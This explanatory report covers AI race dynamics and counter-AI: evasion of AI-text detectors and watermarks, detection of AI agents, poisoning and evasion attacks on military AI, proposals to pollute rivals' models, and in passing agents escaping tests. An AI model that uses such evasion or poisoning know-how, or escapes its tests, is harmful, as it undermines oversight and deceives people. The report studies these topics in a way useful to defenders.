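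Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and to rise as researchers learn what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much better idea of what building a bomb would require. American spending then rose sharply and secrecy replaced publication.

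The two papers' findings differ less than their abstracts suggest. Both find that total ignorance is at least as safe as private knowledge, and that openness is sometimes safer than private knowledge. They differ mainly in whether they assume that a small lead decides the race, although enmity and the payoff from cutting corners also affect the results.

Nobody has measured the decisiveness of the AI race. Several developers now sell models of similar quality, and coming second can still be very profitable, which points to low decisiveness. But if AI starts to improve itself quickly, a lead of a few weeks could grow until nobody can catch up. Openness about capabilities may therefore be safer now than shortly before such self-improvement begins, which is when governments would most want to know their rivals' progress.

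In both models, the teams also know exactly how much risk they are taking and learn only about each other's capabilities, but real developers are unsure how dangerous their own AI systems are. If one company tells the others that its agents escaped from a test, the others may check their own tests, and the warning needn't reveal who is ahead. A government could share such evidence without revealing its best guess about who is ahead.

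Emery-Xu and colleagues also modeled a race in which the loser can cause a disaster, for example through a failed test. All the states then invested less in safety, because each bears the full burden of its own caution while a careless rival can still cause a disaster. This version seems closer to frontier AI, where a developer in third place can also lose control of its agents.

The leader in a technology race can sometimes persuade a rival to hold back by sharing knowledge. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This is roughly the bargain behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states gave up nuclear weapons and got help with peaceful nuclear technology. But if winning the race is very valuable, the pact works only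 for certain sizes of the gap between the rivals.

### The missile gap

In the 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues think he hoped to convince the United States it was too far behind to bother racing. By 1957 the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was well ahead and could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States responded by building its own as fast as it could. When it discovered the truth in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

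Emery-Xu and colleagues use this episode as an example of the danger of private knowledge. Khrushchev's boast frightened the Americans but had the opposite effect to the one he wanted. The United States thought it was weak and took more risk. The researchers suggest that credible Soviet numbers might have prevented the race.

Events after 1961 fit the argument less well. The United States now knew that it had ten times as many missiles as its rival, but it kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965. Correcting the mistake didn't stop the race, perhaps because the factories, budgets and military plans already existed. The case is good evidence that bad information can start a race, but it gives less support to the idea that correcting that information can end it.

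Building more missiles of a known type also differs from racing to invent something. The atomic bomb is a closer comparison. Fear of a German bomb drove the American programme, the Manhattan Project. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb". But the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

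Openness has started races too. Before October 1957, President Eisenhower was in no hurry to launch a satellite. Then the Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit, where anyone could track it, and the United States rushed to launch its own, succeeding less than four months later after a failed attempt in December. In the models, corner-cutting is greatest when rivals are close and know it, as the two countries now did. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals into a race.

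These cases fit the theory fairly well, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it. There are only a few, and each has other explanations.

### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put 338 people in a simple race against each other. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Unsafe choices increased the risk of a setback if the player won or tied. This risk could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

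The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either.

They then looked for other patterns and found that, in one version of the analysis, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development nearly doubled when the rival had just done so. The effect of being ahead or behind, which gave the paper its title, was less certain because it was statistically significant in only one of two versions.

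The result about copying suggests that people respond to what a rival does as well as to its position. If so, seeing a rival behave safely might make a developer more careful. But Fernández Domingos and Han found the copying result only after their original predictions had failed, so somebody should repeat the test. The setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who took the risk, unlike a disaster that hits everyone. Because players could always see their rival's moves, the experiment can't show whether hiding them would have been safer.

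### How close are the real competitors?

The leading American AI companies are very close in capability. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on a capability index run by the research group Epoch AI. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the top than any Google model had been since February. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic set a new record with Claude Fable 5.2.

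The gap between countries is harder to measure. The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so researchers often use the lag of open-weight models as a rough guide. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on a general index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached that score. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it became downloadable on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

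Other measures give different gaps:

| Who measured it, and when | What they compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | About 3 months |

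Epoch AI's figures come from its *Open-weight models*, and the October figure for hacking comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months that the institute had measured through most of 2025. The October estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because Epoch and AISI used different tests and compared different models.

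Open-weight models can still do damage despite a six-month lag in hacking. Epoch AI had GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, study security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model used them to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

The United States' lead over China looks much larger in computing power than in test scores. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. An American official would see a sevenfold lead in chips but might see from test scores that China is only three months behind. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes an October ranking in which the Chinese model Kimi was behind only Claude Opus 5.5 and slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

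How long a company can safely delay a release seems to depend on how its lead is measured. Suppose it wants to hold back a model for 60 days of extra testing. A 93-day lead would shrink to about a month, but if the testing is about hacking and the lead there is six months, the company would still have four. However, an American competitor might release an equally good model in the first week of the delay.

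All these comparisons cover public models, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. The race is therefore partly hidden. Anyone can test the models a rival sells, but not the ones only its staff use, which include the models most likely to speed up AI research.

### Anthropic's weaker promise

In the models, developers become less careful when rivals get close. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause looks like an example. The 2024 version of its policy kept a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The February 2026 version made the promise depend on competitors.

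Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) describes two situations in which the company will delay a highly capable model if necessary. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

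The first commitment closely resembles the formula in *Racing to the Precipice*, since Anthropic's caution depends on its lead. The second depends on knowing about competitors' safety, which neither formal model includes. Neither commitment applies when a competitor is close and careless, or when Anthropic can't tell whether one is. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases but doesn't promise to, so its commitments don't cover the situation in which the formal models predict the most danger.

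Competition was clearly part of the reason Anthropic eased its AI safety restrictions. An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. *The Wall Street Journal* also blamed competitive pressure, an explanation Mowshowitz considers oversimplified but not wrong.

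Anthropic gave other reasons besides its ambiguous test results, including a political climate hostile to regulation. It also doubted that any company acting alone could meet the strictest security standard, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. The research organisation RAND had judged that standard "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote in the policy that the case it worries about, in which one developer pauses while careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". So it weakened its promise because it expected that case to arise rather than because a rival had just overtaken it.

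One company's decision is weak evidence about the whole industry, and competition has sometimes encouraged caution. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023, and OpenAI's pause this September shows that a developer will sometimes accept a costly delay. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that developers are reluctant to promise such a delay unless they know their rivals will delay too.

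### Is it an arms race?

Some critics think the phrase "AI arms race" misdescribes the rivalry. An arms race has traditionally meant states piling up weapons against each other, while most AI companies sell products that could also benefit people in a rival country. If a Chinese model helps find a cancer drug, Americans with cancer benefit too. In the formal models, this corresponds to an enmity well below 1.

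Winning the race may also bring less benefit than it seems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a leader might not get a lasting advantage, because rivals could steal its models or threaten to attack its systems. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leader might lose control of it and nobody would win. The paper concludes that the expected benefits of racing are modestly lower than its supporters assume, though it treats none of these considerations as conclusive.

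Others worry that talking about a race helps to create one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about the risks of race rhetoric in 2018, and later researchers cite them for the concern that it may undermine cooperation on responsible AI. AI Prospects' *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* says that one side's reasonable precaution can look like aggression to the other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing makes it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. It also predicts that racing will encourage secrecy, which would make public debate about the risks harder, and warns that officials afraid of falling behind might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI.

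Based on the formal models, words could have this effect by convincing people that a small lead will settle everything. People would then act as if the race were highly decisive, even if it isn't. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that hype about rapid and certain progress could add to the risk in this way. Their example is less convincing now, because they had in mind the excitement about language models in 2023 and cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. The missile gap is a better example, since Khrushchev's boast that the Soviet Union was turning out missiles like sausages helped lead the United States to build a thousand missiles.

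The usual reply is that the rivalry exists whatever people call it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be safer if they both slowed down. In the paper's model, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's, multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". A country that pauses while its rival continues therefore becomes less secure.

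That fairly describes what many officials fear, but the formula for security leaves out the damage from an AI disaster. Racing therefore looks best to each country largely because of how the formula defines security. In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, where a disaster hurts everyone, a team with a big enough lead chooses to be completely safe.

A stronger reply is that governments already behave like rivals. The Trump administration, which has its Super Intelligence Force, cites the danger of losing ground when it argues against regulation. Officials would be no less worried about a Chinese model three months behind if people avoided the word "race".

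"Race" therefore seems accurate for the companies and, increasingly, for the two governments. "Arms race" is a poor name for the whole competition because it implies that any gain for one side is a loss for the other, and officials who believe that will accept more risk than they need to. The phrase fits the military part much better, including any tools governments build to deceive or disable each other's AI.

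## What is a counter-AI arms race, and has one begun?

Counter-AI means tools and methods for detecting, deceiving, degrading or disabling another party's AI systems. It covers a teacher's program for spotting essays written by a chatbot, and also a dummy tank meant to fool a drone. People use the term for three rather different contests:

- **Detection.** Teachers, websites and governments try to recognise text written by AI, or AI agents posing as people, while others try to make them pass as human.
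- **Cyber defence.** Hackers use AI to find and exploit software flaws, and defenders use it to fix the flaws or mislead the attacking AI.
- **Military deception.** Armed forces try to make a rival's AI see things wrongly, work badly or stop working.

### How each side teaches the other

Suppose one company sells a program that detects AI text, and another sells a "humanizer", which rewrites AI text to evade detection. The humanizer's maker can run its rewrites through the detector and learn from the ones that pass. The detector's maker can then buy the humanizer, produce a million rewrites and train the detector on them. Each company can do this without knowing how the other's product works.

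Defensive measures can also help attackers improve. In software security, a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, which is how the Chinese model GLM 5.3 was able to build attacks on Firefox from Mozilla's fixes. Similarly, an army whose drones are fooled by a decoy can photograph it and add the pictures to its training data.

Rivals also give each other reasons to act, even when they learn nothing technical from each other. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, an essay on corrupting the data used to train a rival's military AI, warns that the United States must expect to face the same methods. A government that takes this warning seriously will start building defences before anyone attacks it, and its rival may doubt that they are purely defensive.

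Opponents adapt to each other much faster when they can see each other's tools. A student can test an essay on an AI detector right away, but an army may not discover its rival's countermeasures until a war starts.

### The ceiling on detecting AI text

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on how well any detector can perform. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text, which is the largest gap between the chance that a machine text has some property and the chance that a human text has it. If 30 percent of machine texts have a property that only 10 percent of human texts share, and no other property has a larger gap, TV is 0.2.

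A detector can't then flag machine texts more than 20 percentage points more often than human ones. If its maker lets it accuse 1 percent of human writers, it will catch at most 21 percent of machine texts. Plotting the best possible catch rate against every rate of false accusations gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random machine text above a random human one. The ceiling is:

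AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance between human and AI text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.68. At a distance of 0.1, the limit is 0.595, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. As models learn to write more like people, the distance should shrink and detection should get harder.

The theorem doesn't establish how small TV is today, and researchers struggle to measure it directly. But they can use the formula to calculate a minimum TV from a detector's score. One commercial detector recently scored 0.98 at telling researchers' original abstracts from AI rewrites of them, which is possible only if TV for those texts is at least 0.8. The theorem does limit how well detectors can perform, but they don't seem to have reached that limit on text that nobody has disguised.

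Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector can often look at more than one text. Say a writing habit appears in 55 percent of a bot's posts and 45 percent of a person's. A detector that looks for this habit in a single post has an AUROC of 0.55. If the posts are independent, counting the habit across 100 of them raises the AUROC to about 0.92, and across 400 to more than 0.99. The number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between human and AI text, so halving TV roughly quadruples the number needed.

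This reply works well for its own example, a social media account with a long history. It doesn't help a teacher with a single essay or an official with one anonymous letter. A longer text helps somewhat, since each sentence adds evidence.

### What detectors catch in 2026

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 642 abstracts of published papers and on AI rewrites of them. Neither detector flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots were common. Pangram missed less than 3 percent of the new abstracts that AI wrote from the articles, and GPTZero missed about 15 percent.

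The researchers then ran the AI texts through a humanizer, and both detectors missed at least 96 percent of them. Yet when AI had only reworked the author's own abstract, Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent and GPTZero 38 to 49 percent. So a student who asks a chatbot to improve her own essay may be more likely to be flagged than one who has it write the whole essay and pays for a humanizer. Karr and colleagues tested only one humanizer, and on abstracts rather than essays, but the gap is large.

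Disguising a text can make it less accurate, though. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) checked 11 commercial humanizers and found that each changed or dropped facts, such as numbers, dates, names or quotations, in 35 to 65 percent of the documents that contained any. These changes might matter to someone forging a government report, though not to a spammer.

Both AI-text detectors and the methods for evading them have gained ground since 2023. Sadasivan and colleagues repeatedly paraphrased watermarked text and cut its detection rate from 99.3 to 9.7 percent. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, applied a paraphraser from that study just once, to ordinary AI text, and one leading detector's detection rate fell only from 74 to 68 percent. They note that repeated paraphrasing and tools built for evasion still work. In one experiment they cite, a rewriting model trained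 by reinforcement learning cut the average detection rate to 0.1 percent.

Shill and Nandi also altered human texts, which earlier tests had mostly not done. Adding invisible characters made one detector flag 98 percent of human documents as AI-written, at a setting meant to flag only 1 percent. Stripping out the characters before running the detector solved this problem.

### Watermarks

Since 2 August, EU law has required providers to mark AI-generated content, though older systems have until 2 December, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). About 190 organisations have signed the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which helps them comply.

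Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a model often has several equally good next words, such as "overcast" or "grey", and that a random number normally determines the choice. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine it instead. Readers can't see the difference, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match it. Anthropic says that the mark will probably survive light editing but not a complete rewrite, is weaker in short passages and code, and identifies only text from Claude.

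*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the open-source version of this kind of watermark on two open-weight models. With false alarms held to 1 percent, the detector identified 39 percent of watermarked prose passages 200 tokens long and 56 to 59 percent of those 400 tokens long. On code, it did barely better than chance. The companies behind Claude and Gemini don't publish their settings, so these results may not apply to those models.

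Outsiders have had trouble checking the commercial watermarks. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) audited Claude without the key and found no watermark in ten attempts, although Anthropic says the model has one. A redesigned test found a suggestive pattern, but the model refused 44 percent of the requests, and the refusals were uneven enough to make the result inconclusive. In October Google opened its own detector to the public. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) points out that a clean scan doesn't prove that a person made the file.

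Watermarks are therefore of limited use to a government worried about foreign propaganda. They catch people who aren't trying to hide, but a propaganda office can run an open-weight model on its own computers and leave the watermark off.

### Spotting AI agents

AI agents are currently easier to detect than AI-written text, because they leave traces of how they behave as well as what they write. In *FP-Agent*, Wang (2026) had people and seven AI browsing agents book flights, shop and use a forum on a test website. Differences in typing, scrolling and mouse movement exposed all seven agents, whereas bot detection from Cloudflare, a large internet company, caught only one.

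Fayolle (2026) got a similar result with six agents in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*. Some agents passed every anti-bot tool in the study, but combining network and browser clues distinguished all six from people. Software meant to hide the agents often made them stand out more. Older methods do worse. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), two detectors that sort visitors into humans and bots mistook 35 and 39 percent of AI agents for humans.

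These are small studies of agents whose developers hadn't yet seen the new detectors. Any developer who reads Wang's paper now knows to improve how their agent uses the mouse. Websites may eventually do better to ask agents to identify themselves and give honest ones a reason to do so.

### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Defenders have to deal with every flaw because an attacker needs only one that works. AI has made flaws much easier to find, and Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) concludes that the standard defences against cyberattacks are no longer sufficient. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since it sells models that find and fix flaws, but the thousands of flaws Mythos Preview discovered in April support it.

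Finding a flaw first doesn't help a defender who can't repair it in time. Suppose AI finds 1,000 flaws in the software a hospital uses, and the hospital's staff can test and install 50 patches a week. The work takes 20 weeks, and attackers can study the published patches throughout. If each patch has a 1 percent chance of breaking something, the hospital should expect about ten failures. Installing the patches without testing them would be faster but cause more failures.

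Something like this may already be happening. In mid-November, a string of outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (November 2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. But the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. This one confirmed case shows that the strain is real, but not how common it is.

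Defenders can also use counter-AI against an attacking agent. The consulting firm Booz Allen argues that defenders can mislead an agent working at high speed, because it relies on what it reads in the victim's network and defenders control most of what is there. The firm reports success in its own tests, but it has an interest in selling the idea, and attackers would presumably respond by training agents to be more suspicious.

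### Proofs that take software out of the contest

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program can't fail in a certain way. It used to be too slow for most software. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

In October, Anthropic and a company called Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are shared code that other programs use. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude turned existing tests into exact statements of what must never happen, then proved that no input up to 64 megabytes could crash the test program with a memory error. The proofs total about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and fixed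 hundreds of bugs that years of automated testing had missed.

Proving software safe could change the contest because a proof that code has no memory errors still holds when attackers have stronger models. A detector of AI-written text, by contrast, may fail against next year's humanizer. Galois, a company that does such proofs, makes the same argument in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* for verifying software instead of racing to patch it.

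The proofs have gaps, however. Anthropic's proofs cover only single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, compiled for the RISC-V family of chips. They also don't rule out logic bugs, such as one that lets a customer claim the same refund twice on a shop's website. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using AI to look for these bugs, and the simplest worked best. This helps both defenders and attackers, since attackers won't need elaborate tools either.

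Tolmach and Klaus (2026) stress in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof also covers only its own model of the program and its own specification, so the hard part is now describing correctly what the software should do. The software that runs a proven program can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes tests of a compression program that had a machine-checked proof, which revealed a memory error in the system that ran it.

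Attackers probably have the advantage for now, at least against organisations that patch slowly. The advantage could move to defenders over several years if they prove the most widely shared code safe and people install it. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* sensibly suggests starting with small, widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, while using quicker defences for everything else.

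### What armed forces say about deceiving AI

The Modern War Institute at West Point describes the main types of attack on military AI, using an imaginary system that learns to recognise enemy armoured vehicles:

- Poisoning corrupts the data the system learns from.
- Evasion presents the finished system with something it will misread.
- Reverse engineering works out how the system was built.
- Inference extracts information about its training data.

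The Cipher Brief adds that a corrupted system still works normally most of the time, so ordinary security checks may not detect the tampering. An army could therefore trust such a system for years.

American officers have been thinking about how to counter AI since at least the Army's preparations for its Futures Command, which opened in 2018. C4ISRNET's *Does the US Army need a strategy to counter AI?* quotes Lieutenant General Edward Cardon, who asked an industry audience to consider that question. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme to make machine learning harder to deceive. The work is defensive, but people who study how to protect such systems also learn how they fail.

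The public case for attacking a rival's AI comes mostly from essays. An opinion article in C4ISRNET (2025) urged the United States to write a doctrine of "AI counter measures" against Chinese systems, with methods ranging from polluting language models to damaging the hardware they run on. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, published an essay arguing that Australia's future lies less in building the best AI than in breaking its adversaries' AI. That strategy may appeal to any middle-sized country that can't afford a frontier model. These essays show what some people want, but governments may be doing much more or much less.

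Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) reports that China's People's Liberation Army is preparing for battles in which AI systems distort each other's picture of events. In an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, one side seemed to destroy the other's artillery in a series of strikes, then learned that it had walked into a trap. The exercise is good evidence that Chinese troops practise deception, but weaker evidence of a special programme against AI, because armies used dummy guns to fool human observers long before computers existed.

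The largest recent American announcement concerns AI itself rather than ways to counter it. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, proposed the Autonomous Warfare Command, in what he called "the fastest peacetime shift in modern military history". It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, and Congress would have to approve it, according to *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*, says it is meant to advance autonomous and robotic capabilities across the armed services.

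None of this makes the command a counter-AI programme, but it will need to protect its drones from deception. The more the United States relies on those drones, the more China gains by learning to fool them.

Counter-AI is unusually hard for outsiders to observe because governments hide most of their budgets, targets and results. Unlike a missile, a method of deceiving a rival's AI may stop working as soon as the rival learns about it, so a government has strong reason to keep it secret until a war.

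### Is it a race in the strict sense?

A contest between states is an arms race in the strict sense only if each builds more weapons, or builds them faster, because of what the other has built.

| Contest | Who is competing | Does each side respond to the other? | Is it between states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting AI text and agents | Makers of detectors, and people who want AI to pass as human | Yes, openly and quickly | Only partly, for example over propaganda |
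| Cyber attack and defence | Hackers, and whoever owns or writes the software | Yes; published fixes guide new attacks | Partly; criminals and companies are involved too |
| Deceiving military AI | Armed forces, mainly American and Chinese | Probably, but little of it is public | Yes |

By this standard, detection is a commercial contest that develops like an arms race but doesn't involve states. Cyber conflict comes closer, because governments take part and both sides clearly adapt, but it began long before AI and private companies do most of the defending.

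Military counter-AI involves two rival countries, but the public evidence doesn't show that either has increased its effort because of the other's, so it doesn't support calling this an arms race. Both armed forces are probably preparing, since any competent army would study how its enemy's weapons fail. A budget or official doctrine that cited the rival's counter-AI weapons as the reason for new ones would be much better evidence of a race than another essay.

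### Would more counter-AI make people safer?

The best argument for counter-AI is that much of it protects people without threatening anyone. A proof that a free software library can't crash helps a hospital in Shanghai as much as one in Chicago. If Chinese engineers download the repaired library, Americans lose only a way of attacking China. Research on making AI harder to deceive could also prevent accidents, because a drone that can't tell a bus from a tank is dangerous even when nobody is trying to fool it.

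But protecting a weapon better also makes it more usable. A team that tests its own country's AI for weaknesses will learn techniques that also work on other countries' AI, so a rival that sees only the team's size can't tell whether the team is meant for defence.

One danger of a counter-AI arms race is haste. An army that expects the enemy to jam its drones' radio links has a strong reason to let the drones choose targets on their own, which would undermine the limits on autonomy that governments are discussing in Geneva. The army may also deploy the drones before testing how they behave when deceived.

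Secrecy also creates risks. A government that finds a weakness in a widely used model can warn everyone or keep it secret for use against a rival. If it keeps the secret, its own hospitals and banks stay exposed to anyone else who finds the weakness. The proposal to pollute language models could backfire in a similar way. Developers everywhere train on much of the same public text, so material planted to mislead Chinese models could easily end up in American ones.

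The worst danger is an accident between automated systems. In 2003, highly automated American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one over Iraq, killing three aircrew, although nobody was trying to deceive the batteries. An accident between two countries' systems could begin if one country fed false signals to the other's surveillance AI to hide a troop movement, and the AI classified them as an incoming attack. That AI might then put missile launchers on higher alert, and the first country's AI might detect the change and recommend the same. Both systems would be working as designed, and officers on both sides may have only a few minutes to work out that there is no attack.

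Governments should therefore spend heavily on defences they can publish, such as verified software, and be very careful with tools that change what a rival's AI detects. Hiding a tank from a drone is fairly ordinary in war, but interfering with a nuclear power's attack-warning systems is reckless because that power could then fire at the country that interfered.

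## Could states hold each other back by threatening sabotage?

A government that fears a rival's AI could also attack the project building it. Its hackers could spoil a training run or cut the power, and in the extreme its armed forces could fire missiles at the data centre. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the expectation of such attacks could keep every country from trying to get decisively ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because the other would destroy it in return.

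### How the threat is meant to work

The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues think a country that had it alone might overwhelm the others as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. A country that built it and lost control could endanger everyone. Rivals would fear for their survival in either case, so they would disable the project before it succeeded. If every government expects this, none has much reason to try to build superintelligence.

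Suppose China learns that an American company is about to have a million AI agents take over its research. Chinese hackers might first corrupt the training run in secret. If the company carried on, they might openly attack its data centres, and China might then threaten a missile strike. American officials who saw this coming would have a reason to limit the project and let China check that the limit was being followed. The United States could threaten a Chinese project in the same way.

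Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to behave roughly like this anyway and want to make that behaviour less dangerous. They recommend an agreed ladder of escalation, data centres far from cities, and eventually inspections and jointly controlled off-switches. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default, but adds that they are stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it.

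### Would a government see the project in time?

Jason Ross Arnold thinks threats of sabotage would often fail to hold states back, because a rival's progress can be hard to see. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he points out that spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm leaves no visible trace. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, although the United States had watched Chinese AI closely for years.

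A government could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, or they might miss a new model design that was a breakthrough. A government that fears sabotage also has a reason to make its projects look less advanced than they are. And spying can speed up the spying country's own project, since an agent who learns how far a rival has got may also learn how the rival did it.

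Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence and that MAIM at least includes measures to improve visibility. They are partly right, because a frightened government might attack even if it had not adopted MAIM. But a government that had adopted it would have attack plans ready, and perhaps hackers already inside its rival's networks, which would make it easier to act on weak evidence.

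The inspections may also be hard to get. *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) notes that the argument is circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to threaten sabotage but is supposed to win them by threatening sabotage.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose the United States and China each review the other's AI projects once a month, and each time the reviewing government has a 0.5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that its rival is about to build superintelligence. Over five years the two governments carry out 120 reviews. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.995^120, or about 45 percent.

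If both governments attacked on every alarm, that would also be the chance of a mistaken attack. The chance would fall to 26 percent if they acted on half of their alarms, and to about 6 percent if they acted on one in ten.

Most alarms would be false even with good analysts. If one review in 1,000 coincides with a real attempt, and analysts catch 90 percent of real attempts but raise about five false alarms per 1,000 reviews, they would average 0.9 true alarms for every five false ones. Only about 15 percent of alarms would be correct.

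These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The calculation also treats the reviews as independent. A data centre that confuses analysts in March will probably confuse them again in April, so false alarms would tend to cluster, which lowers the chance of at least one. Officials would surely double-check before firing missiles, but they could reduce false alarms only by demanding better evidence, and would then miss more real attempts. A government that expects a missed attempt to mean permanent subjugation will probably accept many false alarms. Arnold adds that each side may attack because it expects the other to attack first.

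### Which activity crosses the line?

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at fully autonomous AI research, not at research in which AI helps people. No developer is known to have crossed that line. Even Anthropic, in its own grading, found no research that Claude did without people.

But a developer can approach the line in small steps. If AI's share of the research rises by three percentage points a month, no single month seems to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this "salami slicing" in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Satellites wouldn't help much, because a data centre looks much the same from above whether its agents are doing research or answering customers.

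MIRI objects that full automation is about the last point at which anyone could still react. If AI could then reach superintelligence within weeks, a rival might not have time to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the step to superintelligence at months to years. MIRI would prefer an earlier line, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. An earlier line would be easier to monitor, but it would delay useful AI as well as dangerous AI.

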